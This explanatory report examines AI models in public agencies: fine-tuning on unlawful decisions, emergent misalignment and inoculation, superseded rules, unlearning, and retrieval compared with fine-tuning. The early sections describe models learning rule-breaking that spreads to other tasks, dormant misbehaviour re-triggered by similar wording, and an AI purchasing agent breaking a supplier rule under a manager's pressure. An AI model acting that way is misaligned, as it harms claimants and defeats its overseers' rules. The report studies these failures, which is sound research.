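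An agency could put a sentence such as "This office refuses late claims that the law requires it to pay" before each unlawful refusal in the training data. But Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. The agency's model might similarly behave well on other tasks and still refuse Holt. A sentence describing the exact fault might suppress the refusals too, as one suppressed Spanish in Tan and colleagues' work, but the agency would first have to know which practice was unlawful.

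Inoculation can also leave the behaviour dormant. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for them. The model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6 percent of the time when it was given that instruction again. Training it on false answers it had written itself reduced this to 11.6 percent. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent.

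Other wording can also trigger the behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the word "quarantine" roughly doubled misalignment because it resembled the training instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts triggered the behaviour more strongly when they produced internal activity closer to that produced by the original instruction. This is a concern for an agency because its staff would use the model on the same forms and kinds of file that it saw in training.

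Riché and colleagues propose replacing the instruction with a LoRA add-on. They train the add-on on the unwanted behaviour, leave it attached and unchanged while the model learns the main task, and then remove it. The method left fewer triggers, but its overall advantage over inoculation prompting was uncertain.

### How agency records differ

Models wrote the bad advice in these experiments, but people write most agency decisions, and this difference could matter a great deal. Vetter and colleagues trained models on web pages about villains and domination, using the pages as answers to suitable questions. When the human text was left largely intact, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 4.58 percent of the time and incoherent ones 32 percent of the time. When a model wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, the misalignment rate was 10.42 percent and incoherence fell below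 10 percent. Wang and colleagues also saw only small, inconsistent effects from human-written data. An agency that has a model rewrite its decisions as questions and answers may therefore increase the risk that learned rule-breaking spreads to other tasks.

Li and colleagues' results on format suggest that the official style of agency decisions could reduce the spread of rule-breaking to casual conversation, but it would help less when the model drafts other official documents. The decisions' confident tone does not make them safe, because the bad advice was also presented as correct.

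A model may also fail to distinguish an unlawful decision from a lawful one. If its training data didn't include the ruling on nursing a dying parent, it would treat Holt's refusal like any other. A model trained on more law has more evidence that the officials broke it, and could learn to break rules in a wider range of tasks. Nobody has tested this on agency records, but the rule-breaking seems more likely to spread to similar official work than to become general malice.

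### An experiment on agency records

Researchers could settle much of this by training copies of a model on the same claim files but with different decisions. They could start with published veterans' appeals, choose one legal rule, and have lawyers determine the correct result in each file. Adjudicators would then write the alternative decisions in the usual official style.

| Decisions in the training set | What the comparison would show |
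|---|---|
| All lawful | The effect of fine-tuning itself |
| Refusals under one unlawful policy | Whether unlawful practice spreads |
| Awards under one unlawful policy | Whether the model learns rule-breaking or only harshness |
| Random mistakes in both directions | Whether carelessness has the same effect as a policy |
| Unlawful refusals, introduced as unlawful | Whether stating the context limits the spread |

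Further versions could mix in 5, 20 or 50 percent unlawful refusals. Writing thousands of decisions by hand would be expensive, but Paulo and colleagues got the full effect from about 300 examples, so a few hundred might be enough for a first test. Having a model rewrite one set would test whether machine-written text makes the problem worse. Since the effect of insecure code was most consistent in very large models, at least one model should have more than 200 billion parameters.

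Testers would then try each model on the same benefit, on another benefit, on another agency's rules and on work unrelated to claims. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) offers a suitable example of the last. An AI purchasing agent must buy from certified suppliers when an order exceeds $1,000, and a manager with a tight budget asks it to save money. Existing models often break the rule under this pressure, so the result means little without the lawfully trained model for comparison. For each task k, the spread is:

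Sₖ = vₖ(unlawful) − vₖ(lawful)

Here vₖ is the share of answers that break a rule after each kind of training. Testers should run every task with and without wording from the claims office, in case the model breaks rules only when that wording is present. They should also ask the model to state the rule, to check whether training made the model lose the rule or only stop following it.

Small tests would miss small effects. Testers need about 770 independent answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 3 percent and 1 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. They should also repeat the training several times, because results can vary between runs.

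If S is positive only for the original benefit, the model has learned how one office decides. If S is also positive for other benefits and shrinks as the tasks become less similar, that would support Li and colleagues' account. The most serious result would be if a model trained on unlawfully generous awards also broke the purchasing rule, because harshness towards claimants could not explain that.

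## When the rules or the decision-makers change

An agency's archive can span decades, and both the law and the people applying it may change in that time. If engineers train a model on the whole archive without dates, it learns a blend of periods. For a file x, the probability of denial that minimises the training loss is:

p(deny | x) = Σ wₜ dₜ

Here dₜ is the share of files like x that adjudicators denied in period t, and wₜ is the share of files like x in the training data that come from period t. Engineers set wₜ, perhaps without noticing, when they choose which years to include.

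### A new test for waivers

USCIS can waive the job-offer requirement for skilled immigrants when doing so is in the "national interest", a phrase the statute does not define. A USCIS office in Texas applied a test from 1998 and refused the waiver to a researcher in aerospace engineering. On December 27, 2016, the USCIS Administrative Appeals Office approved the same petition in a precedent decision, *Matter of Dhanasar*. The decision replaced the 1998 test and changed all three of its requirements.

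| 1998 test | 2016 test |
|---|---|
| The work has substantial intrinsic merit | The project has substantial merit and national importance |
| The benefit is national in scope | The person is well placed to carry the project forward |
| Insisting on the usual labour-market check would harm the national interest | On balance, waiving the job offer would benefit the United States |

The last requirement of the old test had caused the most confusion. The USCIS Administrative Appeals Office conceded that its 1998 decision had worded the requirement in several ways. It also conceded that a footnote asking for past "influence on the field as a whole" had become the main standard in practice. A model trained on the older decisions would probably have learned to apply that standard. An entrepreneur with a promising plan but little past influence could fail the old test and pass the new one.

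Afsharrad's dataset contains 1,280 decisions under the old test and 3,484 under the new one, with almost no overlap in time. A model trained only on decisions up to 2015 would reflect the old test, and one trained only on decisions from 2017 onward would reflect the new one. If engineers trained on the full dataset, 27 percent of the decisions would apply the old test, which is no longer in use.

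Suppose adjudicators always refused such entrepreneurs before the change and always approved them afterwards, and entrepreneurs were equally common in both periods. A model trained on all the decisions without their dates would give refusal a probability of 0.27. If it sampled its answers, it would wrongly refuse about 27 of the next 100 entrepreneurs. If it always gave the likelier answer, it would approve them all, but only because the new decisions now outnumber the old. If the new decisions had arrived at a steady pace, they would have matched the old ones in number only around the spring of 2020, and until then the same method would have refused everyone.

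A real model would have some clues about which test applies, since petitions written after 2016 usually argue under the new one. Afsharrad leaves open whether models trained on the earlier decisions would apply the old test to later cases.

### New judges and a new board

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, hears appeals from immigration judges. In early 2025 the Trump administration cut it from 28 seats to 15. NPR's *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy* (2026) reports that 13 of the remaining members joined during one of President Trump's two terms, and that the Board sided with government lawyers in 97 percent of the cases it published in 2025, at least 30 percentage points above the average of the previous 16 years. A Justice Department spokesperson told NPR that the decisions reflect "straightforward interpretations of clear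 statutory language."

After USCIS replaced its waiver test, the old decisions were clearly a poor guide to new cases. When a board's members are replaced, the change does not show whether the old or new members read the law correctly, and a model cannot determine which did by counting their decisions.

The Board also publishes very few of its decisions. It published 70 in 2025, the most in any year NPR examined. It completed 35,362 appeals that fiscal year, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026), so it published roughly one in 500. A model trained on the published cases could give a badly wrong estimate of how often the government wins an ordinary appeal.

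But the Board's published decisions bind immigration judges across the country, so its new members also changed the rules. One decision requires judges to deny bond to people who entered the country illegally. Several federal district judges rebuked the administration's detention policy, yet in January 2026 officials told immigration judges to keep following the Board. A model trained on the latest immigration decisions would learn the Board's position, whether or not higher courts uphold it.

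Official counts of asylum decisions by immigration judges show how much the choice of years matters. The rates below come from the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Asylum Decisions* (2025) and leave out cases that ended without a grant or a denial.

| Fiscal years in the training data | President | Asylum granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Obama | 45.0% |
| 2018–2020 | Trump | 29.1% |
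| 2022–2024 | Biden | 46.6% |
| 2025 | Biden, then Trump | 24.4% |
| 2015–2025 | All three | 35.9% |

A model trained on all 11 years would be about as strict as something between the strict years and the lenient ones, matching neither. Years with more decisions would also influence it more. Judges made nearly three times as many of these decisions in 2025 as in 2015 and 2016 combined, so 2025 would have nearly three times their influence.

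The asylum grant rate had fallen to 5.5 percent by June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). TRAC, a research group that analyses government records, counted 279 judges who resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, or 38 percent of the bench at the end of 2024. But new judges explain only part of the fall. Of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. The national grant rate had also already fallen under President Biden, from over 50 percent to 32 percent. The mix of claims may also have changed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of policy.

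Waiver approval rates also changed, although the 2016 test stayed the same. USCIS approved about 96 percent of waiver petitions in fiscal year 2022 and 55.2 percent in 2025, with a low of 35.7 percent in the last quarter, according to the National Law Review's *What Recent USCIS Data Means for EB-2 NIW, EB-1A Petitioners* (2026). The article attributes the fall to stricter application of the test and notes that the 2022 figure came from a much smaller pool of petitions. The rate had risen back to 55.3 percent by April to June 2026 (Manifest Law, 2026). Splitting the record at December 2016 would therefore separate the two tests but still mix lenient and strict applications of the second.

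### The first months of a new rule

On the day the appeals office announced the new waiver test, only one decision had applied it. If decisions were issued at a steady pace, about 30 more would have followed in the first month, or 2 percent of all the waiver decisions in the dataset up to then. Yet this is when staff most need help, because they have to apply the new test to every pending petition and have no experience with it.

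Ordinary testing would miss the problem. If engineers had set aside a random sample of the archive after that first month, about 98 percent of the sample would have been decided under the old test. A model that ignored the change could still have had excellent accuracy on that sample.

The first decisions are also unrepresentative. The appeals office sees only petitions that USCIS has refused, and officers had refused the early ones under the old test. Easy approvals under the new test would not appear in its decisions. At the Board of Immigration Appeals, examples of ordinary cases may become scarcer. Briseño (2026), in *Immigration Board Finalizes Plan To Quickly Dismiss Appeals*, reports a final rule directing the Board to dismiss appeals quickly unless they raise "novel" issues. If those dismissals contain little reasoning, a model will learn little from them about how a new precedent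 applies to ordinary cases.

A model can fail even when the new rule is simple. Before January 1, 2025, a German tenant who objected to a landlord's notice on grounds of hardship had to send a signed letter. Since then, an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes this change in a set of 312 questions about German statutes. Without access to outside documents, models did much worse on questions about amendments made after their training. *LawShift* (2025), as summarised in *CALRK-Bench* (2026), also found that models often failed to adjust their judgments after a statute changed.

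An agency does not have to wait for new decisions to accumulate. Lawyers could decide old files again under the new rule, as the appeals office did with the aerospace researcher's petition. Redoing a few hundred files would be expensive, but they could include easy approvals as well as refusals. Replacing a document in a search index requires no examples. The next section examines this advantage of retrieval.

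### Date tags

Engineers can label each training example with its date and the rule in force, such as "Decided June 2014 under the 1998 test". The model then learns a separate probability for each period, p(y | x, t), and staff enter the current label when they use the model. This keeps what the periods have in common, which deleting the old cases would lose. For example, the appeals office wrote that the old requirement of merit had held up well, so earlier decisions on that point are still informative.

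Someone has to decide which date determines the rule that applies. USCIS used the date of the decision when it applied the new waiver test to a petition filed before the test existed. Under China's Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, the date of the events usually counts, so a court deciding a dispute in 2023 may have to apply the law as it stood in 2016. A label should also record when a rule stopped applying. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that outdated documents can change a model's correct answers to wrong ones and that stating when the old evidence expired helps larger models.

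A model may not use the dates even when it has them. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on samples from a set of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, half of them under the new code and half under the laws it replaced. The models had to identify which provisions applied without seeing the courts' reasoning. All nine scored above 70 percent on new-law cases and below 25 percent on old-law cases. Most errors came from applying the new code to old events.

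The models correctly identified which version of the law a provision came from at least 88 percent of the time, so missing knowledge was not the problem. Hints about the timing of the law raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14 percent to about 50 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed below 20 percent. More reasoning rarely helped. Fine-tuning on dated examples might work better than hints, but Huang and colleagues did not try it.

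Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, did train models to respect dates. They wanted models to predict past events, including court rulings, using only information available at the time. Their training first rewarded an answer according to n, the number of claims in it that came from after the cutoff date:

reward = exp(−0.5n)

An answer with no claims based on later information earned a score of 1, and an answer with one earned about 0.61. The training rewarded accurate predictions only when every answer in a group was free of later information. The method reduced leakage from 2–13 percent to 0.6–3.7 percent, depending on the task and model. An agency more often needs a model to ignore superseded rules than to ignore later information, and nobody appears to have tried the method for superseded rules.

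Precedents are harder to label than tests with a clear end date. In *Matter of M-K-M-*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Board of Immigration Appeals held that it could consider constitutional arguments when a case requires it. This partly overruled three of its own decisions, from 1949, 2013 and earlier in 2026, so age was a poor guide to which precedents were still good. Labelling all three decisions entirely obsolete would also be wrong, because the Board overruled only part of each. The earlier 2026 decision had quoted the 2013 one, so engineers who labelled only the 2013 decision would leave the old rule unlabelled where it was quoted.

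Date labels also don't determine which administration's practice a model should follow. A model trained on date-labelled asylum decisions would grant about half of claims if staff set the label to 2023, but about one in 18 if they set it to June 2026.

### Weighting recent cases and retraining

Another approach is to give recent cases more weight in training. A common formula halves a case's weight every h years:

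weight = 2^(−a/h)

Here a is the age of the case in years. For a model trained one year after the waiver test changed, with h set to two years and assuming decisions under each test arrived at a steady pace, weighting would raise the new test's share of the training from 23 to 60 percent. The old test would still account for the other 40 percent, although it no longer applied to any new decision. Weighting by age is therefore better suited to gradual change than to a binding decision that replaces a rule overnight.

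When the decision-makers change, giving recent decisions more weight favours whoever is in office. In the asylum data, it would push a model towards the 5.5 percent grant rate without checking whether the recent denials were lawful. If the agency had recently begun to break the law, the model would learn the unlawful practice sooner.

Retraining on new cases can also make a model forget old rules that staff still need for older claims. Prior and colleagues describe a system called LexTempus that leaves the main model unchanged and adds small trainable components as legal language changes. A separate program picks the right component for each question. An agency could similarly keep one LoRA add-on for each waiver test. But Prior and colleagues point out that such systems adapt only after new law has appeared in their training data.

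An agency also cannot safely rely on a model to update the text before retraining. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites a test in which models applied amendments to existing statutes. Their text exactly matched the correct version 50 percent of the time for a single amendment and 21 percent of the time for a chain of amendments.

### Editing the weights

Model editing tries to change one fact without retraining. Many methods treat a matrix W inside the model as a lookup table, in which a pattern k representing a subject produces a pattern v representing what the model associates with it. The editor computes a small change Δ so that:

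(W + Δ)k* = v*

Here k* represents the subject of the edit and v* the new fact. The editor also changes the output for every other k as little as possible.

Editing a fact in a model often changes the direct answer but not related answers. *SUIT* (2025) compared three editing methods on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. Only 19 to 26 percent of the answers that logically followed from an edit changed with it. On two kinds of question that combined the edited fact with another fact, the methods scored 26 to 50 percent on one and zero on the other. They also preserved only 22 to 60 percent of answers about other properties, which should have stayed the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses similar measures, so researchers are still working on the problem.

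In Dana Holt's hypothetical case, engineers might edit what the model learned about the manual's three-month cap, so that nursing a dying parent counts as good cause for full back payment. The model could then state the new rule correctly but still award Holt $600, because calculating the award requires combining the rule with the nine months she missed. The waiver test would be even harder to edit because it involves three requirements and patterns from thousands of decisions.

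### Unlearning the old rule

Machine unlearning aims to remove material instead of replacing it. A common method trains the model to do worse on the text it should forget and to keep doing well on the rest:

L = −L_forget + λL_retain

The first term rewards a higher loss on the old material, and λ sets how strongly training protects everything else. Engineers might put the 1,280 old waiver decisions in the first term and the 3,484 new ones in the second.

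The old material can return when an agency compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits. If the stored values are 0.1 apart, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.31 to 0.34 is rounded to 0.3, just as it would have been without unlearning. The compressed model then behaves as if the unlearning had never happened. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that compression restored more than 80 percent of the forgotten knowledge in some settings. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that some knowledge returned with every method it tested that relied on this kind of training, although the increases were small (0.06 to 0.07 on its scale). Newer methods may avoid the problem. With the method in *KUDA* (2026), the knowledge did not consistently return after compression, though compressing the weights to 4 bits made the model somewhat worse at other tasks.

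Further training can also bring the material back. In an experiment described in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers made a model unlearn business questions, then reversed the unlearning by fine-tuning it on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. The paper attributes such recovery largely to similar sentence structure in the unlearned text and the new training text. Agencies are particularly at risk because their old and new decisions have the same layout and much of the same phrasing. Fine-tuning on this year's waiver decisions might therefore revive the test that engineers had removed, though none of these experiments used agency records.

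Unlearning that lasted would create a different problem, because an official reviewing a refusal from 2014 may need to know the test that applied then. Zhang and Stadie likewise argue that, in prediction, erasing a fact for every date is the wrong remedy because the fact can be valid evidence for one date and off limits for another.

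## Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the model's input, makes a rule easy to replace. But the search can miss the right page, and the model can misapply the page it receives.

### An early comparison

Engineers usually split the documents into passages first. An embedding model, a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then processes each passage d and the question q. The software scores each passage as follows:

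score(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

Here E(q) and E(d) are the two lists, and the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The software puts the k highest-scoring passages into the model's input. In Dana Holt's invented case, a question about late claims might closely match the manual's section on late claims. The court ruling might score lower because it is mostly about caring for a dying parent. If k is small, the input could include the manual but not the ruling, and the model could award her $600 instead of $1,800.

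In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on 910 multiple-choice questions about American news from after the models' training data ended. The models included Mistral 7B, a small open model.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the articles | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the articles and ten paraphrases of each passage | 58.8% |
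| Retrieval | 87.5% |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning with paraphrases | 83.0% |

Fine-tuning on the articles alone lowered the accuracy of another model, Llama 2 7B, from 35.3 to 21.9 percent. The test favoured retrieval, though, because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage in the collection that the software searched. Agency staff also ask questions that no single passage answers.

Better training text has since narrowed the gap. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training a small model on the synthetic documents described earlier gave more than 80 percent of the gain from retrieval, even though the search nearly always found the right passage. The trained model also beat the original when both used retrieval, whereas fine-tuning had made Mistral worse at using it. The more varied training text may explain the difference.

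*How To Train Your World Model* (2026) concludes from earlier comparisons that neither fine-tuning nor retrieval is always better, but that researchers widely agree on using retrieval for specialised or little-known facts. Most of an agency manual is material of this kind.

### Applying rules to new facts

After finding a rule, a model must also apply it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* compared how well Gemini 1.5 Flash reasons from information in its prompt and from the same information learned through fine-tuning. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts caused interference.

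The model answered reversed questions about the fictional celebrities from the reversal experiments almost perfectly when the facts were in its prompt, but failed again after ordinary fine-tuning. Putting the facts in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning for simple logical deductions, such as concluding that all A are C from "all A are B" and "all B are C".

A smaller experiment tested something more like an agency's procedures. The researchers invented a set of rules for transforming mathematical expressions, showed the model some combinations of rules and tested it on others. Examples in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples. But neither method helped much when the model had to work out the properties of an invented category from a single fact about it.

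Adding inferences to the training data largely closed the gap, and in many of the tests the fine-tuned model then did better than the one using the prompt. An agency could likewise work out the consequences of its manual in advance and train on them, but it would have to repeat the work whenever the manual changed. The experiment used one family of models and mostly nonsense words. It also did not test the search for relevant text, so it shows only what a model can do once it has the right text.

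Putting every document in the prompt may not be enough. El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*, tested GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about the international rules for using radio frequencies. The model scored 59.0 percent without the rules, 59.6 percent with the full documents and 70.9 percent with retrieved passages. Retrieval also helped models that other researchers had already trained on telecommunications text. In the best setup, the search found a suitable passage 97 percent of the time, so most of the remaining errors probably arose after the search.

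### When the search goes wrong

Splitting a manual into passages can separate a rule from its exception, as *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns in its account of retrieval from private documents. With the POMS warrant provision, for example, if the search finds the page on stopping payments but misses the section defining good cause, the model gets only part of the rule. Using larger passages or retrieving more of them reduces this risk but gives the model more irrelevant text.

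*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures with a collection of 947 laws, standards and policies on AI. When the collection lacked a recent policy, the search often returned a related but outdated one, and the model gave a confident wrong answer based on it. The search also sometimes returned a similar provision from the wrong country. A national benefits agency could have the same problem with rules that differ between states.

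Mathur and colleagues fine-tuned the search program on policy questions, which made it rank relevant passages higher but did not improve the answers. When they also fine-tuned the model that wrote the answers, using people's preferences between pairs of answers, accuracy fell from 0.605 to 0.559. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 0.777 without any retrieval. An agency might therefore gain more from choosing a stronger model than from fine-tuning a weak one.

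Some systems let the model decide whether to search. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) points out that a model often fails to search when it has just enough information to give a confident wrong answer. Software that searches every time avoids this problem.

### Updates, citations and access

When a rule changes, engineers can replace the old passage in the index without changing the model, as El Kassimi and colleagues recommend. This is much easier than removing the rule from a model's weights, because unlearning can fail or be undone. But engineers must find every copy of the old rule, because the search can still return any old decisions or training slides that quote it.

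Retrieval also makes citation easier because the software records which passages it supplied and can show them beside the answer, while a fine-tuned model has no such record. An official can then open the source and see whether it is a statute or a manual. This makes mistakes easier to catch, although a citation does not prove that the passage supports the answer, as the wrong-country errors show.

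Fine-tuning and retrieval also differ in access control. If engineers train a model on the sensitive parts of POMS, anyone who uses the model might be able to extract them. With retrieval, the software can check a user's permissions before searching. The French state has invited proposals for document databases with separate sections for different users, according to ActuIA's *GenAI the state launches a call for expressions of interest*. An agency could instead train a separate LoRA add-on for each level of access, but it would have to retrain them as the instructions changed.

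### Cost, format and hybrids

Fine-tuning costs money before anyone asks a question, while retrieval adds text to every question. If training and testing a model costs T, and retrieval adds r to the cost of each question, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after this many questions:

N = T / r

If retrieval adds seven passages of 700 words, or about 6,500 tokens, at a price of $1 per million tokens, it costs about 0.65 cents per question. If each round of training and testing costs $20,000, the agency would need about 3 million questions between updates for fine-tuning to break even. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the search, which would lower the break-even point, and the cost of errors that fine-tuning introduces, which would raise it.

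The case for fine-tuning is stronger for format and tone. In the warranty study, fine-tuning taught a model to format its answers. However, another model nearly always gave usable answers once the prompt specified the format, so an agency should try specifying it in the prompt first. Answers in the expected format can also make a model seem more knowledgeable than it is. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that after supervised fine-tuning, it is hard to distinguish better reasoning from familiarity with the expected form of answer.

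Many systems combine the two methods. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) tests fine-tuning the embedding model, the answering model or both in a working retrieval system. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the expected wording changed as follows.

| What they fine-tuned | Exact matches | Training time |
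|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6% | none |
| Embedding model | 18.2% | 0.4 hours |
| Answering model | 32.1% | 2.9 hours |
| Both, separately | 40.6% | 3.2 hours |

Some of the gain from training the answering model probably came from learning to give short answers, since an answer with extra words did not count as an exact match. Training the embedding model took little compute and improved the search itself. It requires questions paired with the right passages, which an agency could collect from its staff helpdesk.

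### France's fine-tuned models

The French government tried fine-tuning early. By May 2025, AgentPublic, the state's page on a model-sharing site, listed four up-to-date models. Two were conversational assistants from the government's digital directorate, DINUM, and two summarised proposed amendments for the tax authority. All four used open models from 2023 as their base.

Another model, fabrique-reference-2, drafted replies to people who had described their experiences with public services on a government site, Services Publics +. Its simplest mode relied on fine-tuning. A second mode searched for replies that the same institution had sent to similar messages and added them to the prompt. According to the model card, this "should solve most hallucinations linked to contact data and links" if similar replies exist. A third mode added information and references from official documents.

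The developers gave no measurements, but their expectation is reasonable. Fine-tuning can teach a model that a reply usually ends with a telephone number without teaching it the right number for each office. Retrieved past replies supply actual numbers, although some may be out of date.

AgentPublic stated that models missing from its list of current models were no longer up to date, and fabrique-reference-2 was not on the list. The list also omitted *albert-spp-8b*, a later AgentPublic model that appeared around January 2025 and whose name suggests it was for the same site. The public code for the government's Albert models had not changed since July 2024, according to a record from Etalab, the state's open-data team.

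DINUM's Albert API service now gives public bodies shared access to a range of models. OECD's *Albert API* (2026) describes it as part of a wider strategy that includes retrieval from trusted sources. DINUM also agreed to test Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026, according to the Ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026) reports that a trial of a general AI assistant began in December 2025 with 10,000 licences.

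The government has therefore moved towards shared general models with retrieval, though it doesn't seem to have announced that these replaced the fine-tuned ones. It hasn't given up fine-tuning either. In late 2025, DINUM still offered public bodies help with both methods through a request form, *Solliciter l'incubateur ALLiaNCE*.

*The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026) reports that after staff at Services Publics + began using AI to search documents, average response times fell from 19 days to three and user satisfaction rose. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the search from that of other changes at the service.

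### The Home Office's policy search

The UK Home Office chose retrieval for its Asylum Policy Search tool. Asylum caseworkers type a question, and the tool finds and summarises relevant passages from the department's notes on conditions in other countries. They must still open the full note before relying on it.

The department tested the tool from October to December 2024 with 50 caseworkers and compared them with 30 who did not have it. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) reports an average saving of 37 minutes per case. Users found the information and references sufficient for 82 percent of their queries. In a survey of 39 users, 79 percent were confident that the tool represented the notes accurately and 5 percent, or about two people, were not. Only 54 percent said they would keep using it.

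A check of sampled decisions found similar quality in both groups. But this is an indirect test of the tool, because a caseworker might correct a bad summary or reach an acceptable decision despite it. The time savings came from the caseworkers' own records. Caseworkers may have saved time by finding the right page sooner, as intended, or by reading less of the note, which would make them less likely to notice an omission.

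The British campaign group Open Rights Group reported in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 12, 2026) that the tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. The group found that the tool used GPT-4o and that the Home Office had no quality control for the tool's output. It argues that because the tool writes new text, it can leave out or reframe facts that matter to a claim. The group also objects that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the AI and has not allowed an independent audit, and it wants the tool suspended.

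A minister had told Parliament that subject experts were still testing the tool with the department's country information team, and that staff could write to a feedback inbox (Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*). Both accounts could be true, since experts can test sample questions without anyone checking the answers caseworkers receive. The department has since said that it regularly evaluates its asylum tools and will publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. The group's most alarming error figures are for a different tool, which summarises asylum interviews, so they are not evidence about the policy search.

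### Missing facts in Colorado

A model can have the right rule and still lack the facts to apply it. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, studied this problem with Colorado's labour department, which gave them its internal guide for deciding unemployment claims. They wrote 250 questions and removed one to four essential facts from 56 percent of them. The correct response to those questions was that the case needed more information.

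In one example, a worker quit after the employer cut the hourly rate from $35 to $25. To receive benefits on this ground, the worker must show that the cut was unreasonable and that he or she objected to it. The description does not mention an objection, so an adjudicator would need to ask.

Four AI systems received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance through retrieval. On questions with missing facts, their average accuracy was 15 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly declared the claimant ineligible in 68 percent of these cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The researchers then added detailed instructions, including one to withhold a decision when important facts were missing.

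| System | Complete cases | Missing facts | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 84% | 8% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 90% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT 5.2, basic prompt | 85% | 30% | 54% |
| GPT 5.2, detailed instructions | 68% | 90% | 80% |
| Checklist method, using Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The instructions made GPT 5.2 much better at spotting gaps, but it also began to withhold decisions in cases it could have decided. The checklist method avoided most of this trade-off by splitting the work into steps. The software first retrieves the relevant requirements in full. One copy of the model turns them into a checklist, a second compares each item with the facts, and a third reviews the result and can overrule the second. The missing items are:

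G = {r in R : the facts do not establish r}

R is the set of requirements that matter in the case. The system decides the case only if G is empty. Otherwise, it lists what the adjudicator needs to find out. Combining any of the three roles reduced overall accuracy to 77 or 78 percent, so the separate review seems to improve accuracy.

Evidence in real files can be ambiguous or contradictory, not just absent, as in these questions. The study also did not test a fine-tuned model, so it does not show that retrieval beats fine-tuning at this task. Past decisions contain few examples of this task, but training on purpose-made examples might work. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), fine-tuning a small model to ask clarifying questions within a retrieval system raised its F1 score from 56.8 to 89.7, higher than that of the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

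### Past decisions in the prompt

Bad past decisions can still influence a model even if an agency keeps them out of the weights and retrieves them only when they are relevant. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a new request and three past cases, then varied the past cases.

They used refund, warranty and insurance policies, along with IRS rules on penalty relief. Every request was a close call, meaning that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved it in some of four attempts and denied it in the others. The past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed. These changes justified approval in one set of cases and denial in the other.

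One customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed an advertised feature. The customer had played for three hours, past the two-hour limit for an automatic refund, so the decision was discretionary. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six attempts when the three past cases ended in "DENY". When the researchers changed only those outcomes to "APPROVE", it approved the request in all six attempts.

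On policies written for the study, switching the outcomes from deny to approve raised approvals by 53.7 percentage points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On the researchers' paraphrases of nine real policies, DeepSeek approved the following shares of requests.

| Recorded outcomes | Past cases whose facts justified approval | Past cases whose facts justified denial |
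|---|---|---|
| All "APPROVE" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| All "DENY" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The effect of the outcomes is the average difference between the top and bottom rows:

[(44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)] / 2 = 41.7 points

The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. With no outcomes shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was about 26 percentage points lower when the request appeared beside cases that deserved approval than when it appeared beside cases that deserved denial. The request may have looked weaker next to strong cases. For example, three hours of play stands out when three other customers each played for less than two.

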